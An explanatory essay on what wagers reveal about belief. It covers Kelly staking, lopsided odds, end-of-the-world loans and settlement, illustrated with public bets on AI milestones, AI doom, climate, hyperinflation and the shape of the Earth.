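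Forecasters also need to be paid in proportion to their scores, because a scoring rule stops rewarding honesty once people care only about finishing first. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football forecasting tournament in his mathematics department. He was leading with a few games to go, and to protect his lead over the head of department, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Someone in second or third place would instead gamble on extreme forecasts.

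The practical drawback is that the bets are often small. A commenter on *Even Odds* who introduced the method in a betting thread reported that two prominent users refused to use it again because their bets had come out much smaller than they expected. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* explains why it is a mistake to scale up the stakes afterwards. Suppose A falsely states 40%, which leaves her risking $7 to win $13, and then suggests multiplying everything by five because the amounts are trivial. She now risks $35 to win $65 and expects to gain $45, which is more than she would have expected to gain by answering honestly. To prevent this, the bettors need to fix k before either names a probability.

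### How much to stake

The same post describes a puzzle posed to two online chat groups about which of two people to bet with. You think an event is 80% likely, and both people will bet against it. Tom asks you to risk 3 units for every 2 you might win, and Ophelia asks you to risk 3 for every 1. Of the 34 people who answered, 18 chose Tom, none chose Ophelia and only five said they needed to know the amounts. Those five were right if the aim is to maximise expected gain. For example, risking $6 to win $4 with Tom has an expected gain of $2, while risking $36 to win $12 with Ophelia has an expected gain of $2.40.

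Maximising expected gain alone is dangerous because it always means betting everything when the odds are favourable. Most people are risk-averse, meaning that losing half their money would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would please them. The Kelly rule, which MacKay traces to Bernoulli and to work at Bell Labs in the 1950s, accounts for this by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, halving your wealth is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing all of it is infinitely bad.

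Suppose a bettor spends a fraction f of their wealth on claims at price c. If the event happens, their wealth is multiplied by 1 + f(1 − c)/c, and if it does not, by 1 − f. For someone who gives the event probability p, the expected logarithm is highest at

f = (p − c)/(1 − c)

and a seller should stake (c − p)/c. At 55 cents the rule tells A to stake 56% of her wealth and B to stake 45% of his.

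Hardly anyone would stake that much on a disputed claim, and with good reason, because the formula assumes that the bettor's probability is correct. Suppose the true chance is 65%, so the bet is still a bargain at 55 cents, but less of one than A believes. If she keeps staking 56% of her wealth on bets like this, each win multiplies her wealth by 1.45 and each loss by 0.44, and in the long run it shrinks by about 4% per bet. Bottazzi and Giachini found in *Betting, Selection, and Luck* (2019) that when two people who are less cautious than Kelly bettors bet against each other repeatedly, luck can decide which of them ends up with all the money.

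Many gamblers therefore stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that this is equivalent to moving one's belief towards the market price and then following the full rule. If A stakes half the Kelly amount at 55 cents, she bets as much as a full Kelly bettor who puts the probability at 67.5%. An onlooker who sees only her stake can't tell whether she is betting cautiously or is less confident in the claim.

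Very small stakes are even harder to interpret. If someone with $100,000 spends $100 on claims at 55 cents, the Kelly formula implies a belief of 55.05%, which is far too precise and almost certainly wrong. People choose $100 because it is a convenient sum. In a comment at Econlib (2010), Zac Gochenour estimated that $100 was less than half a day's pay for an academic, and that the academic's reputation was worth considerably more. He suggested imagining a prominent person who offers to bet for bragging rights, and asking how much more you would believe him if he added $1.

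A stake has to be large enough to deter a bluffer. Someone who thinks a race is a toss-up but gives 3:1 odds on one side loses a third of his stake on average. If the attention he gets for looking confident is worth $100 to him, he will accept any stake below $300. Sincere people will accept those stakes too, so acceptance does little to distinguish them from bluffers. But a stake that deters a famous pundit may be more than a sincere person on an ordinary salary can afford to lose.

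Some bettors stake large sums. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. MacAskill's side pays 20 cents for each dollar in the pot, so the bet makes sense for them if they put their chance of winning above 20%, and for the other side if they put it below. Ho alone risks $200,000 to win $50,000. A Kelly bettor who gave explosive growth a 15% chance would stake a quarter of his wealth against it at those odds, so he would need $800,000 to stake as much as Ho.

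### The Olympiad bet

Forecasters can also bet credibility. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, recorded a disagreement about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

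Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to settle in "epistemic credit", measured in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was 92%, only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

These amounts are what two Kelly bettors would win from each other. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price among Kelly bettors settles at the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. They also prove that each outcome shifts wealth between the bettors exactly as Bayes' rule shifts belief between hypotheses. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had started with $1,000 each, the price would have been 12 cents. A gold medal would have left Yudkowsky with $1,333 and Christiano with $667, a ratio of 2 to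 1. Without one, Christiano would have had $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955.

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that OpenAI's model reached the same level in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

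Christiano's post originally suggested that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more sensible, since neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano largely agreed. He said that people want to know whose general model of AI is better, and that a few hours' thought about a mathematics contest is an imperfect test of that.

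A rough calculation shows how much this doubt weakens the evidence. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that the two numbers reflect the quality of each man's general model, and that otherwise a gold medal was 12% likely whoever has the better model. The probability of gold is then 12.8% if Yudkowsky's model is better and 11.2% if Christiano's is, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.14.

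Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but still poor. His Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better and an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. Another commenter had estimated 30%, which earns almost as much credit against Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky earned against Christiano. Christiano's 8% was close to expert opinion at the time. In a 2022 tournament described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave it 2.3%. The tournament also found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and views about long-run risks, which is another reason not to give Yudkowsky's views about extinction more credit because of this forecast.

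The result mattered more for beliefs about AI. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds.

### Hope's hedge

A bettor who finds two people offering different odds can profit without holding an opinion on the claim. In 2011 Chris Hope, a climate economist at Cambridge, attended a conference of climate sceptics where a speaker said that global temperature had probably peaked in 2008. Hope asked whether anyone would bet on it. Alan Rudge and Ian Plimer each bet him £1,000 at even odds that 2015 would be cooler than 2008. DeSmog's *Climate Science Denier Feels 'A Bit Stupid' After Losing £1K Bet* (2016) gives the exact condition as more than 0.1°C cooler.

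Hope then hedged by betting the other way with James Annan. In *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* (dana1981, 2016), Hope recalls that Annan gave him odds of 4 to 1 and that he stood to win £1,333 if 2015 was cooler and £1,334 if it was warmer. E&E News reports the odds as 5 to 1, with Hope staking £666 against Annan's £3,333.

| Hope's bets | If 2015 is warmer | If 2015 is cooler |
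|---|---|---|
| With Rudge and Plimer | wins £2,000 | loses £2,000 |
| With Annan | loses £666 | wins £3,333 |
| Total | wins £1,334 | wins £1,333 |

Hope's totals add up only at odds of 5:1. At 4:1, he would have had to stake £800 with Annan to make the same profit either way, and that profit would have been £1,200. At 5:1, he in effect bought £4,000 worth of "2015 will be warmer" from the sceptics at 50p in the pound and sold it to Annan at 83p.

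The two bets may not have matched perfectly. E&E News describes Annan's bet as whether 2015 would be warmer than 2008. If that was the whole condition and 2015 had been cooler than 2008 by less than 0.1°C, Hope would have won both bets, for £5,333. With a mismatch in the other direction, he could have lost both. Anyone copying the hedge can avoid that risk by using the same resolution criterion for both bets.

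2015 was the hottest year on record at the time, about a third of a degree warmer than 2008. Hope's hedge covered the temperature but not the risk that a loser wouldn't pay. Rudge paid, but when Hope spoke to E&E News, he had not been able to reach Plimer, which left him with £334.

Hope's combined bets don't show how confident he was, because he expected the same profit whatever the temperature did. An onlooker who knew only about his bets with the sceptics would have overestimated the risk he was taking. Annan did take a risk on his view of the climate. At his odds of 5:1, he needed an 83% chance of warming to break even.

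### Betting on the end of the world

Money can lose its value if a bettor's prediction comes true. If MacAskill's side is right about explosive growth, their winnings may matter less to them because everyone is richer. Someone who predicts human extinction can't collect at all. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this problem in January 2017 by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

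Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it does not, so he needs at least a 50% chance of doom to break even. But he has the money for 13 years. Suppose he would accept $1 today in exchange for (1 + r)¹³ real dollars in 2030 if the world were certain to survive. His break-even probability is then

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

Caplan's break-even chance of doom follows the same formula, with r as the real return he could earn elsewhere, and he profits if the actual chance is lower. If r is 2%, his break-even chance is 35%. If r is about 5.5%, it falls to zero, because $100 invested elsewhere would double in 13 years anyway. Caplan therefore called the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

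The economist Scott Sumner went further in a comment, suggesting that the bet was little more than ordinary lending, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could borrow at less than 5.5% in real terms, he would do better to borrow from a bank, however likely he thought doom was. Both men could also expect to gain from the bet while agreeing on the chance of doom. Suppose they both put it at 20%, Caplan can earn 2% elsewhere and Yudkowsky discounts the future at 5%. The bet is worthwhile for Caplan if the chance of doom is below 35%, and for Yudkowsky if it is above 6%.

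Yudkowsky played down the bet as evidence of his beliefs, writing that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He explained in the comments that he had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars while Caplan kept winning, and had jokingly decided to put Caplan's luck to work for humanity. Another commenter reported a more revealing bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of having to pay is 1%.

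A shorter loan makes the end-of-the-world bet more demanding. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Caplan pays $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will repay an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to the same date in 2030. The table treats this as a four-year bet, although the term is slightly shorter.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
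|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

Doubling money in four years takes a real return of 19% a year, so Colbourn's acceptance is harder to explain as cheap borrowing. In comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which is about an earlier and larger bet of the same kind, he had said he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, which was still cheaper than taking Caplan's money. But he also wrote there about the "signalling value" of such bets, and a person might well pay a high rate on $250 for the publicity.

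Caplan adds that people who took AI doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claims to do so. That would be a fair challenge to someone certain of doom by 2030, but a risk-averse person who puts the chance at 30% could reasonably refuse to borrow heavily, because they would still see a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

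## What a lopsided payout says about belief

When two people bet at 10:1, one needs a 91% chance of winning to break even and the other needs a 9% chance. These percentages are only lower limits on how confident each person is of winning.

### The rule of bounds

The limit is strict for the person who risks more and loose for the person who risks less.

| Odds | Minimum confidence of the person risking more | Minimum confidence of the person risking less |
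|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2:1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3:1 | 75% | 25% |
| 10:1 | 91% | 9% |
| 50:1 | 98% | 2% |

Someone who gives 10:1 odds must put their own chance of winning between 91% and 100%, while the person who accepts may put theirs anywhere between 9% and 100%. Suppose an onlooker initially treats every level of confidence as equally likely, so that the best guess for each bettor is 50%. After learning of the bet, the onlooker should raise the guess to about 95% for the person who gave the odds, but only to about 55% for the person who accepted them.

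A person can take the smaller stake in a lopsided bet and still expect to lose, as Caplan did when he bet Bauman on global temperature. Caplan had asked for 2:1 odds and Bauman offered him 3:1, so Caplan needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. In Bet On It's *Bauman Climate Bet Bleg*, he wrote "I expect to lose this bet" and added that he would not make it at even odds. He claimed no knowledge of the future climate and was betting that climate experts knew less than they thought.

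Caplan's bet implies that he put his chances at 25% or higher, and his remark about even odds implies that he put them no higher than 50%. In general, an upper limit can be inferred only if the person also refuses a bet. If someone accepts 3:1 in their favour but turns down 2:1 only because of the odds, they think their chance is between 25% and 33%.

Both limits assume that the bettor gets nothing else out of the bet. Hope's bet with Annan, for example, was a hedge, so it set no limit on what he believed.

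### Lindzen's 50:1

In November 2004 the magazine Reason reported that Richard Lindzen, a climate scientist at MIT and a prominent critic of mainstream warming forecasts, would bet that global temperatures would be lower in 20 years. Annan emailed him to arrange the bet. Lindzen replied that the magazine had quoted him out of context. "I think the odds are about 50-50," he wrote, and said he would be tempted to bet if anyone gave warming much higher odds than that. The journalist, Ronald Bailey, found that his notes matched the article, but concluded in Reason's *Betting on Climate Change* that he must have misheard Lindzen.

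Annan and Lindzen could not agree on odds, and *Betting on climate change* (Annan, 2005) reports that Lindzen wanted 50:1. Live Science's *Gambling on Global Warming Goes Mainstream* says Lindzen would have won $10,000 if temperatures fell and lost $200 if they rose. He would have broken even with a 2% chance of cooling. Annan took this as evidence that Lindzen believed the chance was 2%, not the 50% he professed.

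That treats a lower limit as an estimate. Someone who thought cooling was 50% likely would have gladly accepted Lindzen's terms, with an expected gain of $4,900. If Lindzen had refused an even bet, that wouldn't have proved anything either, for the same reason that Scarborough's evasion proved little. Offering him odds in between would have been a better test. The table shows what a person who risks $100 on cooling expects to gain or lose.

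| Odds in favour of the person betting on cooling | If they think cooling is 50% likely | If they think cooling is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $0 | −$80 |
| 2:1 | +$50 | −$70 |
| 3:1 | +$100 | −$60 |
| 50:1 | +$2,450 | +$410 |

At a payout of 2:1 or 3:1, someone who sincerely gives the disputed claim a 50% chance expects to make money, while someone who privately accepts the mainstream view expects to lose it. Both expect to make money at 50:1, so demanding that payout doesn't reveal which view a person holds.

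Two of Annan's allies soon offered odds meant to tempt sceptics who said only that cooling was as likely as warming. Annan's *betting update* (2005) reports that the climate modeller William Connolley offered 7:3 on the temperature change over ten years, and that the blogger Brian Schmidt offered 2:1 over ten years and 3:1 over twenty. By September 2005 nobody had accepted. The lack of takers is better evidence about such sceptics than Lindzen's 50:1, but it is evidence about them as a group. Annan does not mention anyone offering these odds to Lindzen himself.

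Lindzen may simply have been driving a hard bargain, since bargainers often open with terms they don't expect to get. Annan roughly estimated a 10% chance of cooling over 20 years. He started from a projected rise of 0.3°C and combined the uncertainty in that projection with natural variability, which gave a standard deviation of 0.18°C and about a 5% chance of cooling. He added another 5% for the possibility of a large volcanic eruption at the right time. At 10%, he could give odds of up to 9:1 without expecting to lose money, so he and someone who put the chance at 50% could both accept odds between 1:1 and 9:1. Lindzen's 50:1 was far outside that range, and by his own estimate Annan would have lost $820 on average.

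A commenter on Annan's article defended the 50:1 odds on different grounds. He argued that if people who warn about climate change are 98% sure the world won't cool, then 50:1 is about fair, and the offer tests their confidence. On this view, Annan's refusal is informative because it shows that he put the chance of warming below 98%, though he had already said so.

Holding out for better odds works only if someone is willing to offer them. Under the *betting update*, a commenter called John described Annan as only a "slight favourite" in his even bet with the Russian physicists, yet John wanted at least 4:1 before he would bet on cooling himself. He compared it to football, where he had backed Northern Ireland to beat England at 14:1 and would not have done so at 2:1. Annan replied that if he was only a slight favourite, the offers of 2:1 and 3:1 should be plenty. John could wait for better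 odds in football because bookmakers compete for customers. On cooling, the best offers that Annan knew of were Connolley's and Schmidt's, and by turning them down John gave up a profit he claimed to expect.

Lindzen also suggested a bet in which he would win $10,000 if the world warmed by less than 0.2°C in 20 years, and Annan would win $5,000 if it warmed by more than 0.4°C. Anything in between would be a draw. Annan thought the IPCC's projection made the two winning ranges about equally likely, so he saw no justification for 2:1 stakes in Lindzen's favour. He concluded that Lindzen's position seemed "more alarmist than the IPCC", again treating the terms Lindzen asked for as a measure of what he believed.

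Reason's account suggests, more charitably, that Lindzen thought he was negotiating with someone who expected temperatures to rise by about 0.3°C a decade, or 0.6°C over the period of the bet. That is twice the rise Annan used. The next table shows how the value of the second bet depends on the expected rise, assuming Annan's standard deviation of 0.18°C throughout.

| Expected rise over 20 years | Chance that Annan wins $5,000 | Chance that Lindzen wins $10,000 | Annan's average result |
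|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6°C | 87% | 1% | +$4,200 |
| 0.3°C | 29% | 29% | −$1,450 |
| 0.2°C | 13% | 50% | −$4,330 |
| 0°C | 1% | 87% | −$8,600 |

Lindzen's terms were poor for his actual opponent, though they would have been generous to the one he seems to have had in mind. It was an easy mistake to make. RealClimate, the blog that published Annan's article, at first printed the IPCC's estimate as 0.3°C per decade, then struck out "per decade" after a reader queried it.

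The bottom two rows of the table also show that Lindzen could have offered Annan much better terms. According to Reason, Lindzen had said publicly that the world could warm by 1°C in a century, which is 0.2°C in 20 years. At that rate, he was nearly four times as likely to win as to lose, so he could have offered equal stakes and still expected a large profit.

Annan's last proposal avoided odds. He and Lindzen would agree on a temperature, and whoever had bet on the wrong side of it would pay one unit for every hundredth of a degree between it and the actual temperature. If one person expects no change and the other expects a rise of 0.3°C, both expect to profit at any agreed figure in between. Lindzen asked how anyone could measure global temperature to a hundredth of a degree. In this bet, an error of two hundredths would change the payment by only two units. The objection is more serious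 for a bet with a sharp threshold, where a tiny error can change the winner. The negotiations seem to have ended there. Lindzen's lack of interest in this bet counts against him more than the 50:1 odds do, though a busy scientist might reasonably have tired of the correspondence by then.

As Waldman noted in 2018, Lindzen would have lost the original bet. At the odds he asked for, it would have cost him $200.

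### Motl's 8:1

A demand for long odds is harder to interpret when the measure that settles the bet is noisy. In 2005 the physicist Luboš Motl said he would bet on cooling over ten years at 8:1, but only if the bet compared a single year at each end. Annan calculated in the *betting update* that even someone who fully expected warming to continue at 0.17°C a decade should give the later year about a 10% chance of being cooler. Individual years vary around the trend by about 0.09°C, so the difference between two of them varies by about 0.13°C.

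Motl needed an 11% chance of cooling to break even at 8:1. His offer was close to a fair bet for someone who accepted all of mainstream climate science, so making it committed him to almost no disagreement. Averaging five years at each end would have cut the chance of cooling to less than 1%, and Annan says that Motl would not negotiate on a bet of that kind. Motl replied in the comments that he had made a childish offer because most people who warn about global warming have "completely childish ideas about statistics". If he meant to catch people with such ideas, 8:1 was a good choice, because anyone who assumed that every decade in a warming world is warmer than the last would have thought they couldn't lose.

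### Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

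Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. That is a bold position given the tasks. Four are things an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two require professional skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

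Even if AI masters all six of the easier tasks, Brundage still needs two of the hardest four. If those four are equally likely and independent, each needs about a 69% chance for Brundage to have a 91% chance overall. Success on one task probably makes success on the others more likely, so the real calculation is more complicated, but nobody could sensibly give these odds without expecting AI to master most of the hardest tasks within three years.

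By accepting the bet, Marcus showed only that he gave himself at least a 9% chance of winning. He and Brundage added a note warning readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds", explaining that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence, not any lack of confidence on Marcus's part. They were right to add it. After 54 people had made forecasts on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast gave Marcus an 83% chance. Someone who agreed with it could have offered Brundage odds of nearly 5:1 and still expected to break even. By the same forecast, Brundage had an expected loss of about $16,300.

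Evidence of what Marcus believed has to come from sources other than the payout. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He has also offered Elon Musk far larger bets on similar questions.

The two men also pledged to donate their own amounts whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he chooses the charity. The bet therefore decides who directs the $22,000. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of 20% of $20,000, or $4,000, and winning gains him 20% of $2,000, or $400. The odds are still 10:1 and the break-even probability is still 91%, but the real stakes are a fifth of the stated ones. If both men favoured the same charity, neither would have any money at stake.

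Brundage's reputation is still at risk, and for someone who advises on AI policy it may be worth more than $4,000. But the reputational stakes aren't set at 10:1. A forecaster who loses a bold public bet may lose little standing if AI comes close, and he gains a good deal if he proves right early. The 91% is therefore less firm than it would be if Brundage stood to lose $20,000 of spending money.

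Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, and his count looks strict in a year when AI was solving long-standing problems in mathematics. The judges may also count differently, since they are to ask whether a task is feasible with something like $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has done it. They have wide discretion and can take months to decide after the end of 2027.

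### Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was arguing on X about how soon AI would do serious mathematical research. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, proposed a bet. Litt, the sceptic, gave three-to-one odds, staking $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by March 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal.

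Besiroglu (2025) gives the terms of the bet in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. The AI must do the research without detailed mathematical guidance and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. It must be able to do this repeatedly, although a single exceptional result would also count. Litt is the judge, and he wrote in the comments that he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear.

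Litt's 3:1 odds show that he thought his chance of winning was at least 75%. Because he meant to decide doubtful cases against himself, he must have thought it at least 75% likely that AI would clearly fall short. This fits his statement when they set the terms that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own. Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning, so he could have accepted while thinking that Litt would probably win.

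In February 2026, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, Litt recalled giving 3:1 and wrote "I now expect to lose this bet." When he made the bet in March 2025, he thought failure was at least three times as likely as success, and he now thought success was more likely. The evidence he saw in between must have had a likelihood ratio of more than 3 in favour of success, or more than 9 if he had privately started out 90% sure of failure. He wrote that he had misjudged both existing and future models, and that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

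Litt conceded in early August 2026, with more than three years left on the bet. No AI-written paper had yet met the standard, but on 1 August OpenAI had announced that its model Astra had produced significant results on several long-standing problems. Litt said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he expected a qualifying paper "very soon".

Litt's early concession suggests that he had very little doubt left, since he was the judge and nobody could have hurried him. By paying $750 at once, he gave up the chance of keeping that money and winning $250 more, a difference of $1,000, so each percentage point of remaining doubt was worth $10 to him. If he still thought there was a 5% chance that AI would fall short until 2030, conceding cost him $50 on average, plus a few years' interest on the $750. A person might pay that much for the satisfaction of admitting a mistake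 promptly, so the concession doesn't prove that he had no doubt.

Losing the bet did not mean he had been wrong about everything. He told Be Giant he had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now calls "definitely not true". He says AI's best work covers a fairly small sliver of mathematics. He had expected slower progress and thought models would need the same range of skills as human mathematicians, but he found that their superhuman knowledge could make up for skills they lacked. In the comments on Besiroglu's page, he had already called the terms an imperfect proxy for the question they were really discussing, whether models would outdo top mathematicians at research. His 3:1 odds are a better measure of his confidence about the written terms than about that wider question.

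### A million dollars for one bitcoin

Even the strict limit on what the person who risks more can believe fails if that person is paying for attention. In March 2023, after several American banks had collapsed, a pseudonymous Twitter user called James Medlock offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, accepted but changed the terms. He would put up $1 million against one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, and would win if a bitcoin was worth more than $1 million after 90 days.

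Taken at face value, the odds of about 38:1 imply that Srinivasan was more than 97% sure of the fastest collapse of a major currency in living memory. But the bet was a bad way to profit from that belief, however strongly he held it. He could have used the $1 million to buy about 38 bitcoins, which he would have kept whether or not the dollar collapsed. Winning the bet would have left him with one bitcoin and $1 million that could not buy another, and losing it would have left him with nothing.

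Buying bitcoin was better in both cases, so even certainty about hyperinflation wouldn't explain why he chose the bet. He chose it for the publicity. He settled early, in May 2023, and paid out $1.5 million, split equally between Medlock, the charity GiveDirectly and developers of the Bitcoin software. He presented the loss as the price of warning people that the government was printing money. He may have believed the warning, since people don't usually spend $1.5 million to publicise something they think is false, but the 97% doesn't measure how likely he thought hyperinflation was.

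The same check applies to other bets at extreme odds. If the bettor could have acted on his belief more cheaply and didn't, the odds are a poor guide to what he thinks. Brundage had no cheaper alternative, because no asset pays out when AI writes a Pulitzer-calibre novel.

### Why people insist on even odds

Srinivasan, Brundage and Litt are unusual in having given long odds. Caplan describes the more common case in *Beating the Odds*, on Bet On It. Someone says they are sure a Democrat will win the 2008 election, Caplan proposes a bet at 100:1, and the person offers only even odds. Caplan had many conversations like this, and he wondered why people who claim to be certain won't give odds that would be "easy money" if they were.

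Part of the answer is that someone giving 100:1 odds must be 99.01% sure just to break even on average, so someone who is 99% sure should refuse. In ordinary speech, "sure" often means something closer to 90%, which justifies odds of up to 9:1. Caplan's puzzle is about people who won't give even 3:1 or 5:1.

He offers four explanations and favours one he calls rational irrationality: people enjoy thinking of themselves as brilliant oracles, and they indulge the belief while being wrong has no consequences for them. When a bet means they could lose money, they suddenly admit to themselves how little they know. Kant's boaster, who would stake one ducat but not ten, behaves in much the same way.

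The second explanation is bargaining. Nobody who can get 1:1 has a reason to give 100:1. Caplan thinks this may have some merit but objects that a person who holds out for even odds usually ends up with no bet. Someone who is 99% sure and risks $50 to win $10 still expects to gain $9.40. Risking $10 to win $10 would raise the expected gain to $9.80, so holding out for even odds puts $9.40 at risk to gain another 40 cents.

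Third, 1:1 may be a focal point, an obvious choice that saves people the effort of negotiating. Caplan accepts this for small bets. For large ones, agreeing on odds should be worth the effort, yet in his experience people are even more reluctant to give odds when the stakes are high. This fits his own explanation, but it also fits risk aversion. At 5:1 the confident person risks five times what they can win, and with large sums that alone may put them off.

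The last possibility is that people think only equal stakes are fair and refuse anything else on principle, even when they expect to profit. Caplan doubts this because hardly anyone objects when roulette pays more for a single number than for a colour. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone at a roulette table agrees on the chances and can see that the higher payout compensates for the lower probability. Two people who disagree about an election do not agree on the chances, so equal stakes may be the only terms that seem to favour neither of them. A person who follows this principle should also refuse lopsided odds in their own favour. Lindzen and Motl both asked for such odds, so they plainly did not follow it, but they were scientists used to thinking in probabilities.

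Caplan regretted that he couldn't think of a bet to settle the question, but a simple experiment would partly settle it. The experimenter would ask people how sure they are of a prediction, then make those who say 99% one non-negotiable offer at 5:1, for a sum they can easily afford. A hard bargainer who is really 99% sure should accept, because refusing can't bring better odds. The experimenter would then ask those who refuse whether they would take the other side of the bet, with the 5:1 odds in their favour. Those who would happily switch have discovered that they were never 99% sure. If they refuse that side too, a norm of equal stakes is a plausible reason.

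## Settling the bet and getting paid

In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed that the Earth was flat, placed an advertisement in the journal *Scientific Opinion*, offering to bet up to £500 that nobody could show "any intelligent referee" a curved railway, canal or lake. Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, had once worked as a surveyor and knew how to demonstrate the curvature. He accepted. Although the terms were more careful than most bettors write today, he regretted the bet for the rest of his life.

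### A bet on the shape of the Earth

In *Letters to John Hampden*, Wallace proposed that he and Hampden each deposit £500 in Coutts bank at once, because he would have to spend money on a telescope and wanted to be certain the trial would happen. The bank would pay out only on a cheque signed by John Henry Walsh, editor of *The Field*. Scientific American's *Wallace's Woeful Wager* calls Walsh an ideal referee because he knew neither man and had decided wagers before. Hampden then asked for a second referee and chose William Carpenter, a fellow flat-earther. The signed agreement required Wallace to satisfy both referees or, if they disagreed, an umpire they chose. The bet was off if either man died, and bad weather would extend the deadline by a month.

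Wallace planned to stand six-foot posts a mile apart along a canal and look along their tops with a telescope. The tops would line up if the water was flat, and the middle ones would stand higher if it was curved. If the Earth's radius is 4,000 miles, the middle of a six-mile stretch should rise 3² / (2 × 4,000) miles, or about 6 feet, above a straight line between the ends. Hampden wrote that he was "perfectly satisfied" with the plan.

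In March they ran a slightly different version on the Old Bedford River, a straight drainage channel in the Fens. Walsh could not act as referee, so a Mr Coulcher took his place. Coulcher thought Wallace had proved the curve, but Carpenter disagreed. Carpenter then refused to help choose an umpire. The agreement had no remedy for that, so the two bettors had to agree by letter to let Walsh decide from the referees' reports. Walsh found a curve of "five feet more or less", roughly what one would expect after allowing for how air bends light, and decided for Wallace. Hampden demanded his £500 back, but Walsh paid Wallace the full £1,000.

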